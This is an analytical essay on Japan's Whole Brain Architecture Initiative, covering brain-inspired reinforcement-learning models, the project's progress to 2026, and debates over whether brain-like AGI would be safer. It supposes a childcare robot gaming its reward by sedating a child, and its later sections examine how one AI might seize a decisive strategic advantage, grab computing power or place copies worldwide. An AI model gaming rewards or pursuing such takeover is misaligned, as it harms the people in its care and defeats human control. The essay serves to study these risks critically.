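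For example, a rat reaches a junction in a maze where the critic's estimate of the juice to come is four drops. The rat turns left and gets no juice yet, but enters a corridor where the estimate is six drops. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 4, which is 1.4. The actor becomes more likely to choose left next time, and if the critic corrects a tenth of the error at each step, its estimate for the junction rises from 4 to 4.14. If the rat had turned right into a corridor with an estimate of only two drops, the error would have been −2.2, and the actor would have become less likely to choose right.

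The striatum is the main entrance to the basal ganglia and receives information about the current situation from the neocortex. In Yamakawa's diagram, neurons in one compartment of the striatum, the matrix, correspond to the component that calculates the value of each action. The substantia nigra pars compacta, a small cluster of cells, corresponds to the component that calculates the TD error, δ. These cells release dopamine in the striatum, and the dopamine signal corresponds to δ. The thalamus relays the output of the basal ganglia back to the neocortex, completing the loop. Yamakawa adapted the diagram partly from a 2008 model by Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv, who placed the critic in the lower part of the striatum and the actor in an upper, outer part.

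The match between dopamine and δ is one of the better-supported ideas in neuroscience. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly, no longer reacted to the juice once a signal reliably predicted it, and stopped firing if the predicted juice didn't come. The formula gives the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and nothing follows it, δ is 1 when the critic predicted nothing, 0 when it predicted the juice, and −1 when it predicted juice that never came.

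A programmer could build this system from the diagram without knowing where the striatum is, as Yamakawa wanted. But the basal ganglia were an unusually favourable case, because neuroscientists had worked out this theory long before WBAI existed, and they had no such theory for most of the brain.

### How to guess what a brain region does

Neuroscientists often identify what a circuit does by finding activity that tracks something outside the brain, as place cells track location. This works well near the senses and muscles, or for signals such as reward, but in much of the brain the activity mixes too many kinds of information to interpret. Yamakawa therefore proposed starting from anatomy, which scientists know for almost the entire rodent brain. His procedure, the Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition method, has three steps. The basal ganglia can illustrate each one, although he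 first used the method elsewhere.

1. **Choose a region and its job.** Researchers map the anatomy of the region and its surroundings, decide where its boundaries are and what its overall function is, and check that at least one component diagram could turn its inputs into its outputs. For the basal ganglia, the function might be learning to choose actions that bring rewards.
2. **List the possible designs.** They split the function into smaller ones in as many ways as they can think of that fit the wiring. In one design, the dopamine cells calculate the TD error. In another, they simply report how much reward has arrived. Both designs fit a connection from those cells to the striatum.
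3. **Reject the designs that conflict with other evidence.** This can come from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or the way that brains develop. Cells that simply reported reward would keep firing at juice that the monkey expected. Schultz's cells did not, so researchers would reject the second design. They would then label the circuits with the functions in whatever designs were left.

The first result came in 2020, when Yamakawa and three colleagues used the method to find which part of the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, keeps track of an animal's position from its own movements. He then applied the method to the signals that areas of the neocortex send one another. By 2021 researchers were also trying it on eye movements and imagination.

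### Too little data, and modules that may not fit together

The third step removes wrong designs but cannot show that a remaining design is right, because many different computations can fit the same wiring. It also removes fewer designs for brain regions that scientists know less about, which is where WBAI needed the method most.

Yamakawa acknowledged that data was scarce. Scientists had described the operating principles of only a few brain regions. Nobody had a comprehensive count of the neurons in each region of the human brain, and the only brain-wide map of signalling chemicals he knew of was for fruit flies. The anatomical map, which he called "chimeric", therefore combined human data for the neocortex with data from rodents and other primates for much of the rest. But he said that the important regions contain similar, repeated structures, and that researchers had already studied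 the signalling chemicals there in detail.

He would keep all conflicting hypotheses in the database to avoid excluding the right one too early. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the work that copying the brain was meant to save. Three rival diagrams for each of ten regions would leave 59,049 combinations, and programmers might have to build much of a brain for each one to find out which was best.

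The brain may also lack the sort of parts that an engineer would recognise. It evolved without a design, and one circuit may do several jobs that are hard to divide among separate components. Yamakawa granted that treating a natural organ like a machine might not work. He replied that natural selection has often given the brain's mechanisms a purpose, and that neuroscientists already assume this whenever they look for the algorithm behind a brain function.

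The second half of the hypothesis, that the connected modules will be generally intelligent, is harder to defend. Yamakawa himself pointed out that learning modules often behave differently than their designers expected, and that they quickly become harder to control as more of them interact. A memory module may work well on its own and then fail because the vision module has changed how it represents the world.

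He proposed to deal with this by first building each system from "stubs", simple components that follow hand-written rules and do not learn. The programmers would then gradually replace the stubs with learning modules, checking that the system still did what the diagram required. This is good engineering practice and should help them find the module that caused a failure, but it does not show that a working combination of modules exists.

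Developers working on separate projects will probably write different versions of the same brain component. For example, a program that finds its way around a building and one that remembers conversations both need a hippocampus. An AGI needs a hippocampus that can do both jobs, because it has to use what it learned in one task to do another. Yamakawa's solution was "merge development". Because both programs refer to the same anatomical map, their developers can see which components to combine, and can keep the more brain-like one or design a new one with the strengths of each. They still have to work out how to merge them, and in 2021 this part of the method was only a plan.

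Another answer was to train the modules together. Tadahiro Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues (2021) suggested in *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* building every module as a probabilistic generative model, which learns what hidden causes are likely to have produced its data. Because all the modules would handle probabilities, engineers could link them and train the whole system at once. This addresses the problem of combining modules more directly than merging finished programs does. It is also closer to training one big network, though the brain's anatomy still determines how the network is divided.

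Yamakawa wanted to judge the results partly by how closely the software resembled the brain. Testers would compare its structure with the anatomical map, its components' behaviour with the diagrams, and its activity with recordings of neurons. They might also damage part of the program and see whether it failed the way a patient with a brain injury does. These checks would show whether programmers had followed the design, but a program could pass them all and still be bad at solving problems. He listed overall performance as a separate test, but had no complete system to try it on.

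### What the project had produced by 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Yamakawa set out four milestones on the route to AGI, without dates. Researchers would first complete the anatomical map for almost the whole brain, then the component diagrams, then a single piece of software covering almost all of the brain. Finally, they would run that software in a virtual world and keep improving it as neuroscience advanced. He acknowledged that "something may still be lacking" even when all the brain's mechanisms seemed to work together, but expected that researchers would by then be able to see what was missing.

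The clearest results were models of individual brain regions. In *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021), Akira Taniguchi, Ayako Fukawa and Yamakawa used the reference architecture to design a model of the hippocampus and neighbouring regions. The fifth hackathon closed in November 2021. In 2023 seven members of the group, including Matsuo and Takahashi, wrote *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development* for a JSAI study group.

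WBAI also tried to get researchers elsewhere to contribute to the database. Its first international workshop, held online in July 2024, had over 100 participants, according to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *[Call for Data & Paper] 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* (2024). A second followed in February 2025. That year WBAI also offered an annual award for brain-inspired AGI research, with a prize of 50,000 yen (a few hundred dollars). WBAI was still active ten years after its founding, but it was a small research community with very little money for the project.

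In May 2025, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues wrote in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems", and proposed a new system for implementing and testing such software. So five years before its target date, the project had not reached its third milestone, and there is no sign that it did so in 2026.

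By then the most capable AI systems were built on large language models, which companies had trained on huge amounts of data without copying the brain's layout. One uniform kind of network had learned to write software, prove theorems and answer questions on nearly any subject. This badly weakens the claim that copying the brain would speed up AGI, though it does not refute the WBA hypothesis, since nobody has connected a full set of modules and shown that they fail. Yamakawa had thought engineers needed the brain to narrow down an impossibly large number of designs, but companies with enough computing power made great progress without it.

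The project's aims changed accordingly. Yamakawa and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji wrote an article for JSAI's journal on "the enduring value" of AGI modelled on the human brain in an "era of universal intelligence". Its subtitle referred to "experiential understanding and partial knowability". The case for building such an AGI now depended on whether people could understand it and live with it, even if another kind of AI reached general intelligence first.

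## The argument that brain-like AI would be safer

WBAI's leaders thought that an AGI modelled on the brain would be safer than other kinds, as well as quicker to build. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found a page on WBAI's website that called building the first AGI "in a form similar to us" a relatively safe choice. Yamakawa gave a fuller version in his April 2017 interview, which also appeared in a shorter edit as the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The case comes to roughly this:

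1. An AI organised like a brain will probably behave and value things much as people do.
2. People will find such an AI comparatively easy to communicate with, even if it becomes far more intelligent than they are.
3. Engineers can break it down into parts with separate functions.
4. Many developers can work on it together, using the brain as their common reference, so no single company is likely to own it.
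5. An AGI that nobody owns is more likely to benefit everyone.

Yamakawa argued that whole brain architecture (WBA) would be efficient because it has separate parts. These parts also matter for safety, because engineers could inspect each one.

Most of this fits what participants at Asilomar had endorsed three months earlier, including alignment, cooperation to avoid a careless race, and superintelligence that benefits all humanity. Yamakawa himself said that giving an AI human-like values seemed equivalent to the value alignment that the Future of Life Institute discussed. He also said that by 2017 the Japanese debate had moved on to whether people could understand and control AI. At the communications ministry's forum that March, he had suggested a safeguard that did not depend on brain-likeness, a network kill switch for AI running in the cloud.

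Yamakawa also did not think it was too early to work on safety. His interviewers raised the view of Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, that such work was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, since nobody knew what an AGI's architecture would look like. Yamakawa replied that people tend to assume things will be fine because they have been fine so far. He could have added that WBAI was proposing an architecture, which would give safety researchers something specific to study.

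### Would it have human values?

Yamakawa gave the example of an AI that looks after children, which would need to understand a child's feelings. He treated this as a case of value alignment, but an AI can understand a feeling without caring about it. Suppose the designers of a childcare robot reward it with one point for every minute that the child is quiet, and a song earns it 20 points while a sedative earns it 120. An excellent model of the child's feelings would help the robot predict both numbers more accurately, and it would then choose the sedative because it earns more points.

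Copying the brain's learning machinery does not solve the problem of choosing what to reward. The reward is an input to the formula for the temporal-difference error, so an engineer could reproduce the basal ganglia perfectly and still reward the wrong thing.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this problem central to *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts he began in 2022. He divides the brain into large-scale learning algorithms, such as those in the cortex, and specific reflexes that evolved in older regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The programmers of a brain-like AGI could write any reward function into its code. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he warns that the wrong code would make the AGI "callously indifferent to human welfare", and that nobody knows the right code. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*,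 he concludes that without a good technical plan, people experimenting with such algorithms would probably create an out-of-control AGI by accident.

It is unclear whether Byrnes drew on WBA. He shared WBAI's belief that engineers could reproduce the brain's ways of learning and thinking, but he saw this as a reason to worry. By his argument, WBAI could address this concern by copying the sources of human motivation as carefully as the parts that learn and plan, but most of the project's early models were of the hippocampus, neocortex and basal ganglia.

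Yamakawa accepted that the right structure was not enough. Dwango's laboratory was studying how an AI could pick up a naive understanding of the physical world, as a baby does, because he thought that an AI that learned differently would not grow up like a human. This extra condition is sensible, but it makes the claim harder to satisfy. Children learn about much more than the physical world. They depend on other people for years and find out what it is like to be hurt and to be forgiven, and a simple virtual world provides very little of that experience.

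Even a perfect copy of a human brain might not be safe, since people with ordinary brains have committed murder and genocide. Most people never do, but laws, neighbours and a lack of power help restrain them, and a superintelligence might face none of these limits. Arakawa (2019), in *Socially Beneficial Agents with Biologically Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, admitted the problem more bluntly than Yamakawa had. Speaking for WBAI at a conference, he listed two side effects of mimicking humans: some humans are "bad, really bad", and humans can become mentally ill.

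Arakawa replied that simulation would help researchers understand human badness and then control it in AI. This works well for small models, such as a simulated amygdala on a laptop, because they can't hurt anyone. It works much less well for a complete AGI, because researchers would have to build it with its faults before they could study their effects. Controlling badness once it is understood is also most of the alignment problem, and Arakawa gave no method for it. He also suggested that simulating mental disorders might lead to cures, which is a good reason to do the research but would not make the AI safer.

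Another question is which human values the AI should have. Yamakawa observed in the same interview that people tend to care more about their compatriots than about humanity as a whole. He compared this to how humans would rank themselves above intelligent water bears (microscopic animals). An AI with the same tendency might care more about other AIs than about people.

His own values were also unusual. As "a very personal view", he thought that intelligence itself was worth preserving, and he imagined a future in which people cared more about its survival than about the survival of the human race. He said that existential risk would fall dramatically if humanity made it its purpose to spread intelligence through space, although this would literally mean "abandoning humanity". An AI that agreed with him would have human values, in the sense that at least one thoughtful human held them, but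 it might be content to let humanity die out.

### Would people understand it?

WBAI hoped that people would be able to understand brain-like AI in two senses. They would be able to talk to it and guess what it would do, as they do with each other, and they would also be able to look inside it and see why it did things.

*Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* supports the first hope. It defends using human behaviour and neural mechanisms to predict what an AGI will do, provided that its designers have reverse-engineered the brain's essential computations. That seems right, since psychologists know a great deal about how people lie, lose their tempers and rationalise, and this knowledge would help predict the behaviour of a sufficiently brain-like AI. But the predictions are less reliable where the AI differs from people. If it has human-like speech and memory but lacks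 human sympathy, its manner will encourage people to trust it when they shouldn't. Arakawa put question marks after his own claims that a human-like AI would be easier to understand and communicate with.

Yamakawa thought communicating with a brain-like AGI would still be comparatively easy once it had become superintelligent. But its similarity to the brain might not last, because an AI that can redesign itself has no obvious reason to keep the brain's layout.

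Modules give engineers a place to start when they inspect a system. If one component is meant to estimate the value of each action and another to choose between them, engineers can record the messages between the two components, or switch one off and see what changes. A single large network has no labelled parts, so researchers must first work out where each function is carried out.

But a module's label tells an engineer only what the module is for. Each module in WBA may itself be a neural network with millions of learned numbers, and Yamakawa described understanding what deep-learning networks have learned as an important technical hurdle. A harmful plan could also arise from several modules whose separate messages all look harmless, so an engineer who knew what every module does could still miss it. Neuroscientists have studied the brain's distinct regions for well over a century and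 still cannot reliably read a person's intentions from them.

Arakawa hoped that simulated humans might "cast light into the boxes" of machine learning. Researchers can record everything in a simulation and run it again, which is a big advantage over a brain. But they can do the same with any neural network, whether or not it resembles a brain.

### Bostrom's case against partial copies

Bostrom thought that a partly brain-like AI was one of the worse options, and explained why in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014). He used the term "neuromorphic AI" for a system that borrows elements from biology but combines them in a way that is not fully realistic. WBA fits this description closely.

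He objected that programmers could succeed at this without really understanding what they had built, like a student who passes an exam by copying a classmate. He preferred a mathematical approach that starts from first principles, because it would probably force the developers to understand their system deeply and, ideally, to prove theorems about how it would behave as it became more intelligent.

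Bostrom's book ranked the routes in a similar way. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, summarised the reasoning as a J-shaped curve. An AGI that programmers design from scratch is relatively clean. As the design becomes more like a brain, it gets messier and it becomes harder to give it the values its designers choose, so expected safety falls. Safety rises again only when the copy is close enough to the brain to have human compassion, as an emulation of a particular person might. Neuromorphic AGI is at the bottom of the curve because it has much of the brain's messiness but lacks human compassion.

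The curve illustrates an argument rather than data, since nobody has built any of these systems and measured how safe they are. But it exposes a weakness in WBAI's case. Yamakawa wanted to use the brain only as a coarse reference and still have the AI inherit human values, but those values might depend on the details that a coarse reference leaves out.

A close copy of the brain also has problems. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, notes that an emulation might have to be more faithful to preserve human values than to be an economically useful worker. It adds that human nature may be a poor template, since humans are often not very nice. One reader suggested elephants as a better template because they don't hunt or make war, but another pointed out that elephants kill hundreds of people every year.

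WBAI had a fair answer to the exam comparison. Its method, at least in the form Yamakawa published in 2021, required people to propose a function for every circuit before anyone wrote the software, like a student who copies an answer but then has to explain each line. The explanations might be wrong, but the programmers could not simply copy the wiring without trying to explain it.

Bostrom's ranking also depended on what brain-like AI was compared with. He disliked "brute force" methods, which substitute computing power for insight, for the same reason that he disliked neuromorphic AI. The large language models that companies later built are much closer to brute force than to a mathematical design with theorems about its behaviour, so WBA compares better with them than with the AI that Bostrom wanted. However, language models became very easy to talk to by learning from human writing, without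 a brain-like layout, and their developers still have to work hard to align them. This casts some doubt on the idea that easy communication and shared values come together.

Some later writers also looked to the brain for ways to make AI safer. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* called for research into what makes the brain both flexible and dependable, so that engineers could apply it to AI. This proposal is more modest than WBAI's claim and easier to defend, because engineers can borrow a useful mechanism without assuming that the rest of human nature is safe.

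### Would open development help?

WBAI's mission was to make human-friendly AGI "a public good for all of mankind". Yamakawa feared that private control of WBA would defeat this aim. He also expected AI to widen the gap between people who could use it and people who couldn't, and thought the resulting anger might lead to war. One remedy he suggested was a monthly basic income of 70,000 to 80,000 yen (about $700 to $800 at the time) for everyone in Japan.

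Many English-language safety researchers also worried about private control. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes, and it might ease the race to build AGI, since a company has less to gain from rushing to develop something its rivals can download.

Openness could also make the race worse, a central concern of Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful laboratory is two years ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months to test its system for safety. It can run the tests and still be 18 months ahead. If it publishes everything as it goes and its lead shrinks to two months, the same tests will put it four months behind. Bostrom thought the short-term effects of openness looked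 mostly good, but that the later effects were complex.

Yamakawa's own account of existential risk makes openness look even more dangerous. He thought the greatest danger was a growing number of decision-makers, human or artificial, who could each destroy everyone. He asked his interviewers to imagine a large field where everyone carries a bamboo spear, and then a small room where everyone has a bomb. People in the field may kill one another, but they are very unlikely to wipe out humanity. Ten people with bombs might manage to watch and trust each other, but ten billion could not.

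He suggested that one could estimate humanity's "half-life" from the number of people with such power and the share who would want to "push the big red button". If N people have a button and each independently has a probability p of pressing it in any year, humanity survives the year with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and for small p its half-life is about 0.69/(Np) years. With a probability of one in a billion, the half-life is about 69 years for ten million people and about seven for a hundred million. Yamakawa doubted that such a calculation was very useful, because it leaves out everyone who would try to stop the button from being pressed. But it shows why he cared so much about the number of people with such power, which would increase if everyone were given an AGI.

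He suggested that people could reduce the danger by spreading out into space and by having AIs monitor other AIs. He also predicted that the United Nations, governments and companies would control the technology together. None of this explains how an international body would control an AGI that anyone could copy, and he acknowledged that nobody yet had a strategy that would ensure complete safety.

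A further difficulty is that Yamakawa supported open development while forecasting that AGI would lead to superintelligence within days or months, the situation in which openness is riskiest. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* argues that openness makes most sense if AI improves slowly, because the world would then have many roughly equal AIs and time to adjust them. If AI goes from below human level to far above it very quickly, people have to prepare beforehand, and whoever switches on the first system may not have.

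Krakovna asked which parts of AI research should be open, since a developer can publish some things and keep others private. Safety tests seem good to share, but a finished AGI, which WBAI ultimately wanted to make public, is a much harder case. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* later described a similar trade-off for general-purpose AI models, in which open release allows outside oversight and spreads control more widely but also makes misuse easier as the models become more capable.

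*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* goes further and treats knowledge of the brain's algorithms as dangerous in itself, because somebody could use it to build superhuman AI. By that standard, a correct and complete version of its brain map was the most dangerous thing WBAI could publish. WBAI had no such map, and the software it shared in these years was nowhere near AGI. Its openness therefore did little harm, but it was also never tested as a safeguard.

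### How two surveys classed WBAI

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, twice tried to find every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45. Academic projects mostly aimed to advance knowledge and were less likely to be active on safety, while corporate projects more often stated a goal of benefiting humanity. The 2020 update found 72 projects in 37 countries, partly because the search was wider. Most were not active on safety, and a few dismissed the subject.

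Fitzgerald and colleagues classed WBAI's goals as humanitarian and its engagement with safety as "active", both unchanged since 2017. They listed WBAI as a small to medium-sized open-source non-profit supported by Panasonic, Toshiba and Toyota.

This put WBAI among the more safety-minded AGI projects of its day, but the standard was low. A project was rated "active" if it was trying to make its own AGI safe or said that it supported safety work elsewhere. WBAI's rating was based on a remark on its website about building an AGI similar to people. Susaro, a small American company, received the same rating although its founder had dismissed a class of AGI doomsday scenarios as logically incoherent. The survey relied on public information and on searches mainly in English, and it still listed Yamakawa as Dwango's director of AI more than a year after he had left.

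WBAI's rating therefore depended on the disputed claim that a brain-like AGI would be safer, as did the safety value of much of its other work. In 2019, for example, it promoted the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest that tested AI agents on skills that animals have, run by people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Britain. WBAI offered a $4,000 prize for the most biologically plausible entry.

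## Takahashi's 2018 analysis of whether one AI could dominate

Yamakawa worried about a world in which many people and machines could each destroy everyone. Bostrom had given more attention to what he called a singleton, an AI too far ahead for any rival to challenge. Koichi Takahashi of WBAI, who also worked at RIKEN and Keio University, asked what conditions a singleton would require and whether limits from physics or the theory of computation would prevent one.

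Takahashi presented his analysis in Japanese at JSAI's annual conference in June 2018, and the society's journal printed a revised version that November. The English version, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, did not appear until 2023. His WBAI colleague Naoya Arakawa helped translate it.

### The singularity in JSAI's journal

The technological singularity is roughly the point at which machines surpass people and progress becomes too fast to foresee. JSAI's journal covered the subject a year before Bostrom's book, in a special issue on "coevolution with superhuman intelligence" that Yamakawa, Wagatsuma and Yoshida (2013) introduced.

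Yamakawa started a lecture series called "Singularity and AI" in the July 2017 issue of JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence*, while he was the journal's chief editor. In the same issue, Satoshi Kurihara asked what "exceeding human" means. Hideyuki Nakashima, a sceptic, argued in the title of his January 2018 article that the singularity "is not near". Hiroshi Nakagawa wrote about multiple AGIs in the May 2018 issue, and another contributor wrote about science-fiction films. Takahashi's paper appeared in the seventh part of the series, in the November 2018 issue, alongside an article by Yamakawa on how a society of machine intelligences might get past the singularity. Yamakawa was no longer chief editor by then, so the series did not depend entirely on him.

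Takahashi also brought English-language safety research to the journal's readers. He and Tomohiro Inoue edited a feature on AI and society for the September 2017 issue, which included the research priorities that Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark had drawn up around the time of the Puerto Rico meeting.

*Viewing Singularity from Various Perspectives* (2018), listed just before Takahashi's talk at the 2018 conference, criticized debates about the singularity as ambiguous or argued from a single point of view. Takahashi avoided these problems by making no predictions and giving no probabilities or dates. He wanted to find the points at which the future could branch.

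### Four outcomes

He described four possible long-term outcomes:

- **Singleton:** One AI keeps improving itself until it has a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow world domination.
- **Multipolar:** A singleton is technically possible, but treaties, politics or the AIs' dealings with each other prevent it. A shift in power or an act of terrorism could still produce one later.
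- **Ecosystem:** Technical limits stop every AI before it gains a decisive advantage. Many AIs depend on each other, and people depend on them so heavily that nobody can switch the network off, as with the internet or the power grid today.
- **Upper bound:** The AI that people design stays below human level and never learns to act without human instructions.

Bostrom had already written about singletons and multipolar worlds. Takahashi's main addition was to distinguish between a world where nobody takes over and one where nobody can. He credited Yamakawa with the idea of an AI ecosystem, and noted that a multipolar world could count as an ecosystem of superintelligences.

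He also tightened Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, requiring that an AI have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. An AI that ran the world for centuries but remained open to some attack that nobody thought of or dared to try would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition but not by Takahashi's. Some of his arguments against a singleton work only against the stricter kind.

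His starting assumptions also count against a singleton. He assumed that people will eventually build anything physically possible and profitable, which makes powerful AI likely. But he also assumed that inventions spread at a constant rate and that temporary imbalances of power settle into an equilibrium. These last two assumptions come close to assuming the answer, because the worry about a singleton is that one AI might pull too far ahead before its inventions spread or power rebalances. Takahashi did allow that a chance event could set history on an irreversible path.

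### Six constraints and the order of the branches

Takahashi listed six constraints that could stop AI from advancing towards a singleton:

1. **Autonomy:** whether an AI can handle unfamiliar situations without human direction.
2. **Self-improvement:** whether it can design a better version of itself without more computing power.
3. **Energy:** how much computation it can get from each joule.
4. **Hardware:** how fast it can develop better physical components.
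5. **Relative advantage:** how much more capable than its rivals it needs to be.
6. **Locality:** how far apart its components can be before delays slow it down.

The first branch is whether AI ever becomes autonomous. If it doesn't, the world stays in the upper-bound scenario. Takahashi thought physics allowed autonomy, since a machine that computes the same things as the brain's connections should have the same abilities. He was less sure that anyone could build one at a realistic cost, but he pointed out that people who cannot design a human-level machine might still design one that improves itself to that level. By 2026, large language models had made the upper-bound scenario hard to defend.

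Takahashi expected autonomous AI, once it worked, to spread to almost every part of society, because a machine is more useful the longer it can run without directions. AIs and people would come to rely on each other, as in the ecosystem scenario. An AI would have to overcome the other limits to move beyond that scenario.

How easily an AI can improve itself depends largely on whether it can be divided into modules that can be improved separately. Suppose it has six modules, with ten candidate designs for each. If engineers (or the AI) can improve each module separately, they need to test 60 designs, but if every module affects all the others, they may have to test a million combinations. Takahashi noted that nobody had shown that a human-level system, or the brain, could be divided in this way, though WBAI's plan depended on it. His point also complicates WBAI's case for safety, because the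 separate modules that let engineers inspect an AI would also make it easier for the AI to redesign itself.

Hardware limits how much an AI can improve through better software. To develop new components, the AI has to form hypotheses and test them, and even thinking a million times faster than an engineer would not make a physical experiment finish sooner. Simulation often doesn't help, because a simulation of unfamiliar physics has to work at a finer level of detail than the thing being studied and usually runs slower than real time.

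The last branch separates the multipolar world from the singleton, and Takahashi saw two ways a singleton could arise. In an "outward intelligence explosion", an AI takes control of most of the world's computing power. In an "inward" one, it repeatedly rebuilds its own hardware, turning a small lead into an exponentially growing one. He observed that autonomous agents generally have reason to acquire computers and sensors, because better predictions help with almost any goal. Omohundro's example of the chess machine follows the same reasoning. Whether the world stays multipolar may therefore depend on whether designers can limit that tendency. This is an alignment problem, and Takahashi listed "AI alignment" among the paper's keywords, but he did not propose a solution.

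### How much does energy limit a superintelligence?

Erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Physicists call this the Landauer limit. At room temperature (300 K) it comes to:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Takahashi put the energy of one switching operation in a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules. He described this as about 10,000 times the limit, although the ratio is closer to 3,500.

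He then estimated the minimum energy needed for a whole arithmetic operation. An operation on numbers with N bits of precision loses about N bits in an ideal design and N log N bits in a more realistic one. With N = 10 and base-2 logarithms, the more realistic design loses about 33 bits (10 × 3.32). Multiplying by the Landauer limit gives roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Takahashi's figure was 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which is ten times too high and makes the limit look tighter than it is.

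Takahashi estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, so each uses 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or 10,000 times the corrected minimum. A machine working at the limit could do as much computation as 10,000 brains on the same 10 watts. It could match a million brains on one kilowatt, about the power of a small electric heater.

Takahashi concluded that physics does not rule out an ordinary device with the computing power of a brain, and the corrected figure strengthens this conclusion. He also concluded that conventional computers would need a great deal of energy to go far beyond human performance. That may be true of the computers people build, but little of that energy need comes from the Landauer limit. Even a machine no more efficient than the brain could do the work of 100 million brains on one gigawatt, the output of a large power station.

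These numbers are rough because nobody knows how many calculations the brain does. Matching the brain's calculations also wouldn't produce intelligence without the right software. But even if the brain did a thousand times as many calculations as estimated on its 10 watts, a machine at the limit could match ten brains on the same power. Takahashi acknowledged that energy might not be a fundamental barrier, because the limit doesn't apply to computations that lose no information, which some quantum and DNA computers might perform. The limit also applies equally to every AI, so it doesn't prevent one from getting ahead of the rest.

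### Why more computing may buy little foresight

Takahashi argues that if rival AIs control similar amounts of energy and material, the one that best predicts what the others will do has the advantage. It has to predict further ahead than the time its rivals take to react and the time its own signals take to travel. Otherwise, it will be responding to a situation that has already changed.

But each further step of prediction takes much more computing power. If an AI is planning against a rival in a contest with ten options at every step, it has to consider 10 possibilities to look one step ahead, 100 to look two steps ahead, and a trillion to look twelve steps ahead. With a thousand times the computing power needed for twelve steps, it could look only fifteen steps ahead. Because foresight grows with the logarithm of computing power, Takahashi concluded that an AI would need an exponentially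 large lead to be sure of repelling every attack.

Takahashi overstated how often extra computing power gives logarithmic returns. He said that many problems take polynomial or exponential amounts of computation. Only the exponential ones give logarithmic returns. If the work grows with the cube of the problem's size, a thousand times more computing power handles a problem ten times as large. A better method can also avoid most of the search, as a good chess player ignores most legal moves.

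A small gain in foresight, such as three extra steps, can also be a large advantage. A chess player who always sees three moves further than the opponent will probably win nearly every game. Takahashi's argument gives reason to doubt that an AI could guarantee victory against every possible move. It gives much less reason to doubt that an AI could win nearly all the time, which would be enough for the kind of domination Bostrom had in mind.

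### Light-speed delay and disagreeing copies

No signal travels faster than light, so an AI with widely separated parts has to wait for them to communicate. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres to the other side of the Earth, but it crosses a 30-metre building in a ten-millionth of a second. An AI spread around the planet therefore cannot use all its parts on a problem as quickly as a rival in one building can react. Takahashi also used integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, to argue that a unified mind needs its parts to exchange information, but the point about delay does not depend on that theory.

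Takahashi thought this limit was much stricter than the one on energy. He applied it to science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 suggestion that a computer network might "wake up" as a superintelligence. Takahashi thought such a mind would respond too slowly to have much ability to predict or manipulate real-world events.

The speed of light may protect fast machines from each other, but it seems to give humans very little protection from them. Takahashi put the brain's response time at about 100 milliseconds, so a planet-sized AI could exchange signals between its most distant parts about as fast as a person reacts. It would be slow compared with a compact AI, but not compared with a parliament or an army.

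An AI could also avoid the delay by placing copies of itself around the world in advance. Takahashi argued that the copies would have trouble staying coordinated, and cited two results from computer science.

Under the CAP theorem, no system that keeps copies of the same data on several computers can guarantee all three of consistency (every copy is up to date), availability (every request gets an answer) and partition tolerance (the system keeps working if the network splits). If the cable between copies of an AI in Tokyo and London fails, each copy can keep acting on information that may be out of date, or at least one can wait for the connection to return so that the two stay in agreement.

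Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved the other result in 1985. If messages can take any length of time and even one computer may crash, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the remaining computers will agree in finite time. Roughly, this is because they cannot tell a crashed computer from a slow one.

Takahashi accepted that engineers can usually get around both problems if they can wait for failures to be repaired. He claimed there is a limit on how quickly a distributed AI can be *sure* of responding as one. That is right, but copies with the same goals do not need to agree on every action. Officers with standing orders can fight for days without hearing from headquarters, and empires governed provinces that took months to reach by letter. Empires also lost provinces when governors rebelled, so an AI might have reason to worry about what its distant copies would do. But neither theorem rules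 out a singleton that tolerates some delay and occasional mistakes.

### Slowing an AI down may be enough

None of Takahashi's constraints makes a singleton impossible, but they could still prevent one by slowing the leader down. Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* explains why. He compared the length of the "takeoff", the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, with the gap between the leading project and its nearest rival. If the rival is months behind, a leader whose takeoff lasts days will finish before the rival starts, whereas a takeoff lasting decades gives the rival time to copy or steal what it needs. Bostrom therefore thought a fast takeoff would probably produce a singleton and a slow one would probably leave several powers.

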